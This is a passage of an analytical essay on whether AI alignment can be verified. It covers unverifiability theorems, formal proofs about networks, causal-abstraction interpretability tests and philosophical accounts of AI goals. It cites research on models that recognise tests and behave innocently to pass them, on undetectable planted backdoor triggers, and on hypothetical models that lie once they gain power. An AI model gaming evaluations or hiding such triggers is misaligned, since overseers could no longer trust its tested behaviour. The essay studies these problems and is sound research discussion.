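*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, preprint, June 2026) challenges this escape through finiteness. It argues that no verifier for general AI can be all three of infallible, complete and tractable. An infallible verifier never certifies an unsafe system, a complete one certifies every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

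Gumbau Mezquita answers Melo and colleagues with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether it holds in all finite structures. Each structure is finite, but there are infinitely many of them. Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. However, he concedes that exhaustive search can, in principle, certify any one fixed finite structure. A particular network on a particular computer is such a structure. For that case, he claims only that the search would be intractable in the worst case, and he compares it to chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions.

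Engineers usually deal with this trade-off by giving up completeness. Their tools certify a system only when they find a proof that it is safe, and reject the rest, including some safe systems. An engineer whose design is rejected can simplify it and try again. Neither the theorem nor the chess comparison gives an estimate of how much useful behaviour a developer would lose this way.

In the second half of the preprint, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether a program's safety status survives the change. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide this for every program. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because keeping the same status under Φ is a property of what a program computes, and only some programs have it. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing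 can have a lasting certificate.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, which again rules out only a single algorithm that works for all cases. An agent could add one French word to its dictionary every night and pass every command through a filter that it can't modify and that denies all access to the backups. Its behaviour would keep changing, but a short proof would show that no future version can access the backups. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to granting this when he writes that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of modifications, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

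Ordinary training also fails one of the theorem's conditions, which is that programs with identical behaviour must have successors with identical behaviour. Consider a tiny network that computes w₁ × w₂ × x. The weights (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both make the output equal to x. Now apply the same step of gradient descent to both, with a step size of 0.1 and a loss that rises by 1 for each unit increase in the product w₁w₂:

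(1, 1) → (0.9, 0.9), with product 0.81

(2, 0.5) → (1.95, 0.3), with product 0.585

The two networks behaved identically before the step but not after it, so someone who reads the weights has information about the next version that behaviour alone doesn't provide. This doesn't make training easy to verify.

Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. He argues that a weaker supervisor will miss violations, and that an equally capable one will be just as hard to verify as the system it supervises. But a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found. In proof-carrying code, one of the containment methods he discusses, the AI has to attach a safety proof to each action, and a fast checker inspects it. This method is also incomplete, because the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long.

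He also proves that for any testing scheme that examines behaviour on a finite set of inputs and passes every system that does well on them, there is a sequence of systems that pass at every stage but misbehave on other inputs. This is because a program can behave well on the test set and badly everywhere else. He acknowledges that whether any deployed system is like this is an empirical question.

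### Arvan's argument from untested conditions

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an essay for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that nobody can know, even by testing, that a language model is aligned before it misbehaves. His argument does not depend on any theorem about computation.

He begins by arguing that the number of functions ChatGPT might have learned is practically infinite, because it appears to have about 1.75 trillion parameters and users can give it an uncountably large number of prompts. A maximum prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but 10^5000 is still large enough for his argument.

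He then argues that any evidence will come from a tiny part of this range. Models have never had power over humanity, for instance, so no test has shown what they would do with it. This seems right, and the tests that can be run can also mislead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which models could tell that they were being tested and behaved innocently to pass.

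Arvan next argues that infinitely many functions fit any body of evidence. Arvan compares "tell humans the truth" with "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity", where the AI gains power at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies. All data from before that moment fit both. The date has since passed without such a change, which rules out one function but leaves countless others with later dates. Testers can check for date triggers by typing any date into the prompt, but real power is much harder to fake, and other triggers can be harder still to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a trigger in a network that no feasible amount of input-output testing will detect. That result concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident.

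Arvan concludes from these steps that alignment research is attempting the impossible. An obvious objection is that all reasoning from experience has the same problem. Every observation so far is consistent with gravity failing in 2027, 2028 or any later year, yet people still build bridges. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* considers this example and responds that preferring the simplest explanation is safe enough with nature, but not with language models, because their learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences.

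The comparison with gravity refutes the step from "the evidence fits other functions" to "nobody can know". Arvan's own remedy also needs induction. He recommends policing AI and giving it incentives, as societies do with people, but incentives help only if someone can predict how a model will respond to them. But the comparison doesn't show that models are as easy to extrapolate as falling objects, because a model, unlike gravity, may behave differently when it is being tested.

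Another reply is that training isn't equally likely to produce every function that fits the data. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) filled small networks with random weights and recorded which functions they computed. With seven yes-or-no inputs there are 2^128 possible yes-or-no functions, about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. But some functions came up many times, and these tended to be simple. This undermines any attempt to calculate the probability of misalignment by counting functions. Belrose makes a similar objection to arguments that models will probably scheme because so many possible goals would lead them to. These arguments depend on the assumption that each possibility is equally likely.

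A preference for simplicity counts against "tell the truth until a certain date", which adds an exception to a simple rule. It helps much less against "say what the user will approve of", which is hardly more complicated than "tell the truth" and gives the same answers wherever users recognise the truth. The agent that wants a low bill and the one that wants approval present the same ambiguity. Developers cannot yet choose reliably between equally simple rivals like these, and *Returning to ARC* describes the tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude.

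Researchers can inspect a model's weights as well as its answers. Two models that run on the same code and answer even one prompt differently must have different weights. The complete evidence therefore distinguishes an honest model from one that will lie later, even if all their answers so far have matched. Arvan counts interpretability research, the study of a network's internal workings, among the methods that provide too little evidence, but Quanta Magazine likens researchers' access to a network to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron.

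This evidence is hard to interpret. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods for finding belief-like or desire-like states inside models are too fragile, and that researchers should ground claims about these states in behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) says the discovery of interpretable structure in large models proves that some understanding is possible, but grants that the amount of understanding safety requires may be intractable. So Arvan is right that passing tests can't guarantee alignment, but he hasn't shown that good evidence of alignment is impossible to get, and his argument gives no way to estimate how likely misalignment is.

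### What can be proved about real networks

Formal verification tries to prove from a network's weights that it has a precisely stated property for every input in some range. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this is hard even for simple networks of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. They proved that deciding whether such a network can produce an output of a specified kind is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

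The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let an input of 1 mean true and 0 mean false, and consider

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 otherwise. For "not a", the network uses 1 − a. A puzzle with 50 such conditions becomes a network that adds up 50 of these terms, and its output can reach 50 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Extra units handle inputs between 0 and 1. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

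NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the networks people use may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved that some safety properties hold for whole ranges of inputs, and they found inputs that violate others.

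Newer tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove local statements, for example that no small change in pixel brightness will alter the label of a particular photograph. An agent's inputs don't stay close to known examples. Also, no one has a formula for "deceives the user" that a verifier could apply to lists of tokens.

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, a brute-force proof of the model's accuracy has to run all 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. But the researchers knew that the model gave more weight to larger numbers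 and copied the one with the most weight to the output. They could bound its accuracy by checking how strongly each number would outweigh its competitors, without running every combination.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of a model's mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. Proof length and tightness can therefore also test an explanation, because an incorrect account of the mechanism won't support a short proof with a tight bound.

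Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier research had seemed plausible but gave no useful guarantee. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers on a clock face, and found a compact way to bound layers that earlier proofs had to check piece by piece.

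These networks are tiny, and their tasks have known correct answers. Gross and colleagues identified an obstacle to extending the proofs beyond such cases. An explanation of a network leaves small unexplained remainders, and a proof has to assume that they all shift the output in the worst direction. If 100 remainders could each shift the output by 0.1, the proof must allow for a shift of 10. If their directions were random and independent, the typical shift would be only about 1. Over many layers, the worst-case allowances build up until the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

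*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes using heuristic arguments, which give up the certainty of proof. A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, and the estimate is then revised. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails once in a thousand runs. The initial estimate is one in a million, but it rises sharply if someone finds that the same activation can disable both. The paper presents such arguments as a possible alternative to interpretability and formal proof that might be easier than either, partly because people may not be able to understand a model's workings at all. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong if nobody has noticed a connection.

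## Levels of description and when a higher level can be trusted

The short proofs about networks that pick the largest number relied on describing the network as attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. This description mentions no individual weights, but it describes the same system as the list of weights, at a different level. A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system, with its own regularities. For example, a laptop sorting names can be described as a pattern of voltages, a series of machine instructions, or a program that puts names in alphabetical order. Someone who wants to know which name will come first can ignore the voltages.

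Saying that a model has a goal describes it at a high level. Such a description could make the model's behavior much easier to predict, but only if the regularities it describes hold in the cases that matter. It could also be simple and appealing but have little to do with what happens inside the model.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines, set out three levels of description in his 1982 book *Vision*. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

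Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level it adds prices, and addition is the right operation because a customer's total shouldn't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level it might add decimal digits from right to left or work in binary. At the implementation level it might be made of gears or transistors. Someone who knows only that the register adds can predict the total for any basket, but not how long the machine will take or what it will show if the total doesn't fit on the display.

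In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers usually lack an account of a neural network at Marr's algorithmic level, between its individual numbers and its behaviour.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three levels at which people can predict a system's behavior, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designers intended, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

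The intentional stance can make a chess computer's moves much easier to predict. Nobody could predict a move by tracking the current through every transistor. Working through the program, as the design stance requires, is easier but still impractical by hand, since Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Yet an opponent who has left a queen undefended can immediately predict that the computer will take it, using only the rules of chess and the assumption that the computer plays to win.

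Predicting a chess program's moves from its beliefs and desires gets harder when several moves are about equally good, and it can fail outright. In the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue made a baffling rook move. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, later explained that a bug had left the program unable to choose, so it had picked a move at random. No one could have predicted that from the program's beliefs and desires, though someone who had found the bug in the code might have.

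In other cases the intentional stance works but adds nothing. Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer predicts no more than knowing that it switches the heating on below 20 degrees. Dennett chooses a stance by how well it predicts.

### The glider and its conditions

Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" takes its main example from John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

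One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears after four steps in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. This gives a law about gliders that doesn't mention the rule for cells:

distance moved = (number of steps) / 4

After 400 steps the glider will have moved 100 cells diagonally. Computing the same result cell by cell on a 200 by 200 grid would take 40,000 × 400 = 16 million updates.

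The law fails if the glider meets debris, such as a block, which is a square of four "on" cells that stays the same unless something disturbs it. A glider that runs into a block may disappear or turn into something else. The rule for cells still predicts every cell correctly throughout the collision, but there may no longer be a glider for the higher-level law to describe.

In the Game of Life, we can say exactly when the law is safe to use. No influence travels faster than one cell per step, so the state of the cells around the glider's predicted position at step 400 depends only on the initial state of cells within about 400 cells of that position. If that region initially contains only the glider, the prediction is certain. Checking the region once takes far less work than running the whole grid for 400 steps.

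Nobody can derive the conditions under which "this agent pursues the user's approval" stays true. Developers may know that the description has held in every test, but not what would make it fail. The same problem arises with ordinary objects. Someone who knows only that a mercury tube and a strip of two bonded metals are both thermometers might expect both to work in an oven at 500°C, but mercury boils at about 357°C. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) treats this dependence on conditions formally and sorts high-level models by the assumptions about the environment that each needs to be valid.

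Dennett's example has further levels. With enough gliders, one can build a working computer inside the Game of Life that could run a chess program. An observer could then predict the program's moves by looking for good ones, without thinking about gliders or cells. But one stray glider could damage the computer, and the predictions would then fail for a reason unrelated to chess.

### Testing a description by intervention

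Dennett judged a description mainly by how well it predicts. Researchers can also test a description of a neural network by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the description still holds.

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a complex one when interventions on the simple model correctly predict the effects of matching interventions on the complex one. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets the others respond as usual.

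Imagine a corridor with nine numbered cells. A network receives the agent's position and the location of a goal, and outputs "left" or "right". The proposed high-level model has three variables, the position P, the goal G and the action A:

A = right if G > P, and left if G < P

The test begins with a map between the two models. A researcher picks one group of activations in the network as the candidate for G and another for P, and leaves the rest out. The researcher must also specify which values of those activations count as "goal at 9" and which as "goal at 2".

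Next the researcher intervenes on both models. In the base run, the agent is at cell 5 with the goal at 9, and it goes right. In a source run, the goal is at 2, and the researcher records the candidate goal activations. The researcher then repeats the base run, replaces those activations with the recorded ones, and lets the later layers compute an output. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The matching change to the high-level model keeps P at 5 and sets G to 2. Since 2 is less than 5, the rule predicts left.

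Finally the researcher compares the outputs. If the network also goes left, the two models agree on this swap.

One agreement is weak evidence, partly because the source run may have been a poor choice. If the agent was also at cell 5 in the source run, it went left, so the recorded activations might encode the decision "go left" rather than the goal's location. In a better source run, the agent is at cell 1 and goes right to reach cell 2.

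| What the swapped activations carry | Result if the source agent was at 5 | Result if the source agent was at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The location of the goal | left | left |
| The chosen direction | left | right |
| Nothing that affects the action | right | right |

When the agent is at cell 1 in the source run, only the first hypothesis predicts a move left. The corridor network is imaginary, but researchers have edited the activations of real networks trained to solve mazes.

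Researchers can check every swap in a very small network, but only a sample in a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that receives two pairs of shapes and outputs whether both pairs match or neither does. Their high-level model first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. With three possible shapes there are 3^4 = 81 inputs, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for a swap of one answer, and 81³ = 531,441 for swaps of both answers from separate sources. They confirmed by computer that the network and the high-level model agreed on all of these combinations.

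### Scoring the agreement

The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the simple model and the network give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a score of 100% means the simple model is an exact abstraction of the network, and that a lower score measures how closely it approximates one.

An average can hide which cases fail. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a simplified model of addition that keeps only the tens. For 12 + 13 it computes 10 + 10 = 20, which is correct once the last digit of 25 is dropped. For 17 + 25 it computes 10 + 20 = 30 instead of 40. It is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations. Its average error is therefore 4.5, although each answer is either exactly right or off by 10. Similarly, a description of an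 agent could agree with 99% of swaps and fail only on ones that involve access to the backups.

Swaps that shouldn't change anything also inflate the score. Suppose the corridor agent always starts at cell 5, always moves towards the goal when nobody interferes, and has the goal on its right in 90% of runs. If a researcher picks base and source runs at random, the goal is on the same side in both with probability

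0.9² + 0.1² = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

In those cases the rule predicts that the agent will keep going the same way, so a researcher who picks activations with no effect will still score 82%. If the swap works in half of the remaining 18% of cases, the score rises to 91%, which sounds close to success. Geiger and colleagues note that in the extreme case where the base and source are the same input, the measure is equivalent to ordinary accuracy.

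Reporting a separate score for the swaps that should change the output fixes this. The useless activations then score 0%, and the half-successful ones score 50%. The other swaps can still reveal side effects. If replacing a goal at 9 with a goal at 7 makes the agent turn left, the swap has disturbed something besides the goal.

### Many explanations for one network

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of some tiny networks that met the field's usual criteria. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, for example:

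(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

The two formulas always give the same output but take different steps. For example, if both inputs are 1, both brackets equal 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second.

Méloux and colleagues used interventions to test two candidate algorithms on the network. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the activations with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that can do the task alone. They found 85, which had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps.

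Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first approach and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Choosing by simplicity didn't single out one explanation either.

These networks are far smaller than a language model and do much less. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, which gives some hope that a network with many tasks has fewer competing explanations. But they found no clear further fall beyond about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that passed. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, but they think anyone who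 believes it doesn't has to show why.

An explanation may not have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute over one popular method. Critics objected that it could produce its effects through normally dormant pathways, and defenders replied that its explanations still helped people predict and manipulate the network.

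That seems to me a good reply only when the rival explanations agree about everything anyone might want to do, and not just about the swaps researchers have tried. For example, "the activations carry the goal" and "the activations carry the chosen direction" make the same prediction when the source agent is at cell 5. But if an operator moves the agent to cell 1 and inserts the activations for a goal at 2, the first explanation predicts that it will go right, and the second predicts that it will go left.

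### When the map does the work

Another objection is that almost any algorithm for a task will match any network that performs the task if the map between activations and high-level variables can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

The proof makes several assumptions, two of which explain most of the result. One is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost. The other is that at each layer, some setting of the activations will produce any given output. A complicated enough map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to values that produce that output. For the corridor, the map could amount to a long table. The entry for "base goal 9, source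 goal 2" would contain activations that make the network output "left", even if those activations have nothing to do with goals.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. The task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the two names appeared. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. Those models were untrained and couldn't do the task, so the score can't have been evidence that they used the algorithm to do it.

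This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the score alone. One way to reduce it is to test the map on new kinds of input. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, not that a map learned from limited data will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, which tests on the original names would not have revealed.

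Researchers can also restrict the map, commonly by allowing only linear maps, which combine activations in fixed proportions, as a rotation does. In the experiment with names, a flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including the start. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed its ability to do the task. The linear score is therefore more informative, but only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks don't always do so. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a real mechanism, but if they allow any map, they will find a mechanism whether or not the model can do the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks and recommend deciding case by case.

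Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an ordinary English language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add one unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections and so can't affect anything.

To put numbers on the example, let the extra unit be −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". Let the grammatical number of the subject lie along another direction, at −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A linear map can treat the diagonal between these two directions as a single feature. Now swap that feature from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man. The sentences differ by 4 in gender and by 0 in number, and a swap along the diagonal moves both coordinates by half of the total difference, which is 2:

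(gender, number): (−2, −1) → (0, +1)

The subject now counts as plural, so the model writes "are". Gender has no connection to the verb in the model, but the experiment seems to show that gender controls it, because the map linked a direction that separates the inputs to another that changes the output.

An ordinary run would expose this mistake, because the unaltered model still writes "is" after "the woman". An incorrect account that also fits the model's normal behaviour would be harder to detect. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features using linear maps in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that a correct explanation must match the network under intervention, but that a match doesn't prove the explanation correct.

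The same thing could happen with the corridor agent. Suppose the network stores the colour of the goal but never uses it. A map could combine colour with the direction of travel, so that inserting "blue" makes the agent turn left. Before concluding that the agent avoids blue goals, a researcher should check whether it does so when nobody has changed its activations.

### Comparing rival explanations

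These problems suggest that an explanation should have to do better than rival explanations, as well as score highly. The best experiment is one where the rivals predict different results, such as the source run with the agent at cell 1. To design such an experiment, someone must first think of the rivals. Méloux and colleagues found 56 algorithms for XOR within a modest limit on complexity, but nobody could list every possible algorithm for predicting the next word.

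*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to avoid part of this difficulty. Its method tests whether two models work in the same way without anyone having to say what that way is. The method copies model A and alters parts that have no effect on how A does the task, so the copy should still work as A does. If model B also works in the same way, comparing activations shouldn't reveal whether the copy came from A or from B. The method repeats this for many copies of both models and gives a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the two models' copies are indistinguishable by this comparison.

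Sun and Toneva tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its members. They turned the programs into networks and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program scored high against each other. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against counting programs.

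So the method can detect internal differences between models with nearly identical outputs, at least on a toy problem. Sun and Toneva also applied it to real language models, on the task of identifying which of two people receives something. The average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found the two families do the task differently.

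This would be useful but limited for an unfamiliar agent. If a developer understood one model's method well, a high score between that model and a new one could show that the new one uses the same method. But a high score between two models that nobody understands shows only that they are alike, which they would be if both sought the user's approval.

The result also depends on the level of description. A program that sorts in ascending order and one that sorts in descending order are the same at a level where the only step is "sort the list", but they differ at a level that includes the order. Sun and Toneva therefore define an interpretation relative to a chosen level, and their test can't determine which level a researcher should use.

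### The level as a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should treat the level of description as a hypothesis. Interpretability researchers usually start with a favourite kind of object, such as a single unit, a direction in the activations or a circuit of several parts. If they find something interesting there, they tend to assume that the network organises the behaviour at that level.

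Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond selectively to one feature of a task, but researchers could still read the information about that feature from the rest of the population after excluding those neurons. A neuron's selectivity therefore doesn't show that the brain keeps the information only there. It would also be wrong to assume that single units never matter, since altering them has meaningful effects in some image networks.

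Hu and colleagues recommend testing the levels of description next to the one a researcher favours. If the researcher finds one unit in the corridor network that tracks the goal, they should check whether other units carry the same information and whether the agent still reaches the goal without that unit. If they find a pattern across a whole layer, they should check whether a few units are enough to produce the behaviour. These checks are a minimum, but the researcher needn't search every possible level.

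The test must also distinguish a part that does a particular job from a part that merely affects behavior when disturbed. When researchers briefly silenced one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song broke down at once, which suggested that the region was essential for singing. But birds with permanent damage to the same region later recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depended on its signals. Similarly, if overwriting some activations makes the corridor agent wander, those activations may contain the goal, or the new values may have disrupted later layers. The goal hypothesis predicts more specifically that the agent will head for the cell whose activations the researcher inserted.

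Leaving out detail can make an explanation better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Suppose it pecks at a crimson card. Someone who thinks it pecked because the card was crimson might wrongly expect switching to a scarlet card to stop the pecking. "Because it was red" leaves out the exact shade but is a better guide to changing the bird's behaviour.

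Hu and colleagues think the strongest reason to trust a level is that its regularities hold when the levels below change. They cite studies in which the algorithm for a task stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. They also cite a case where a method for finding features produced different individual features on each run, but the broader region of activations they occupied was reproducible. Researchers could check the corridor network the same way by retraining it from several random seeds. If a variable for the goal appears every time, but in different units, then "goal" is a better level for predicting the agent than any list of units. That would be evidence about only one simple task, and philosophers disagree about what else a system needs to really have a goal.

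## What it means for a model to have a goal

Suppose every retrained version of the corridor network contains a variable for the location of the goal. Some philosophers would say this variable gives the network a goal if it drives the agent's moves. Others would say the network has a goal whenever assuming one explains its behaviour well, whatever researchers find inside. Still others doubt that goals are more than a convenient summary of habits, and some think the only goals in a language model belong to the characters it plays.

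These accounts differ even on whether thermostats and chess programs have goals. They matter in practice because a developer who wants to change a model's goal needs to know what to change and how to tell whether the change worked.

### The best interpretation of behaviour

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. It turns Dennett's intentional stance, a method of prediction, into an account of what having a goal is. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses the view because language models can apparently use new names to refer to new things, which is hard to explain if a model only passes on human text, as a photocopier does. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have beliefs, desires and intentions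 on this view, and that it doesn't presuppose consciousness, sentience or intelligence.

Interpretationism works well for a chess engine. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board almost always becomes a queen, but occasionally a knight is better. Someone who assumes that the engine plays to win will expect a knight whenever it is the winning choice, even if the engine has never chosen one and its past habits give no reason to expect it.

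Philosophers disagree about which facts an interpretation has to fit. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) contrasts two accounts from the 1970s. Donald Davidson allowed his interpreter only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person and asked what beliefs, desires and meanings they supported. Only Lewis's account would let someone interpreting an AI system use its weights.

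The view has a problem when two interpretations fit the observed behaviour equally well, as with the two server agents, one of which wants a low bill and the other the user's approval. An interpretationist can reply that the goal has to fit an agent's whole policy, including what it would do on inputs it has never received, and that the two agents differ on some of those inputs. The goal is then a definite fact, but past behaviour may not reveal it. And if two agents had policies that matched on every possible input, Davidson's interpreter would have to give both agents the same goal, however differently the agents worked inside.

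### A state that represents an outcome

On the representational view, a goal is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and drives the system to bring it about. A system can represent an outcome without having it as a goal. Chalmers points out that an AI system might represent a war because it believes one has started or because it is trying to start one. Finding the right concepts isn't enough to identify a goal either, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

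Friedman and Duede take their conditions for desire from earlier work on language agents. To be a desire, a state must have content that can match or fail to match the world, have causal powers, and dispose the system to act in ways that would bring the content about if the system's beliefs were true. For example, the server agent might have a state that represents "the bill is lower". The state is working as a goal if it makes the agent look for machines to shut down, and as a belief if it makes the agent report a saving to the finance department.

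Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are only available. He suggests that a neural network would encode the active ones in its activations and the rest in its weights. A server agent translating a menu might therefore have a goal about bills that is not encoded in its current activations.

This view can apply to very simple systems. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims for 70. He calls these "generalised" attitudes, partly to avoid arguing about whether the thermostat has a mind. He accepts that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms that researchers may need to replace with more precise ones.

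In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act in language models. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein see an advantage in starting from representations, because people have less behavioural evidence about language models than about humans but have "perfect internal access" to them. Friedman and Duede doubt that this access is enough, because on some richer accounts, what a system desires also depends on what captures its attention, what it takes pleasure in and what it counts as a reason. They think checking for these may require watching the system in many environments.

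In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe a case that is harder for the representational view to explain. A hospital program asks a language model for N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate the chance that each plan leads to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Suppose the classifier gives 2% to a standard operation, 1% to one with extra checks, and 0.1% to a plan in which staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. The program might pick the operation with extra checks if it has ten plans to choose from, but it might find and pick the endless cleaning if it has a million.

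Belrose and Pope argue that "minimise lawsuits" is a poor description of this program. Raising N wouldn't make it blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training data would lead it to give such a plan an extreme score. Someone who holds the representational view could reply that the program does have a goal, a low score from the classifier, and that its designers misnamed it. That seems right, but it means that a developer who finds an internal objective learns little until they also know which plans score best on it.

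### A summary of many habits

Belrose and Pope defend goal reductionism, the view that a trained AI learns many habits that different contexts activate, and that people may then choose to describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They contrast this with goal realism, on which the goal is more fundamental than the behaviour and explains it. They count Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland and Alex Rosenberg among the philosophers sympathetic to some form of reductionism. Dennett fits under two of these accounts, since he also thinks that talk of goals describes real patterns in behaviour.

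They mainly argue against the idea of a "goal slot", a part that holds the goal and is separate from the machinery that pursues it. Some hand-written chess engines have something like this. A simple engine might count 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtract the opponent's total from its own, and search for moves that lead to the highest score. If a programmer multiplies the score by −1, the same search tries to lose pieces in every position. Even this edit has a side effect, because the engine also uses the score to predict its opponent's replies and now expects the opponent to try to lose pieces too.

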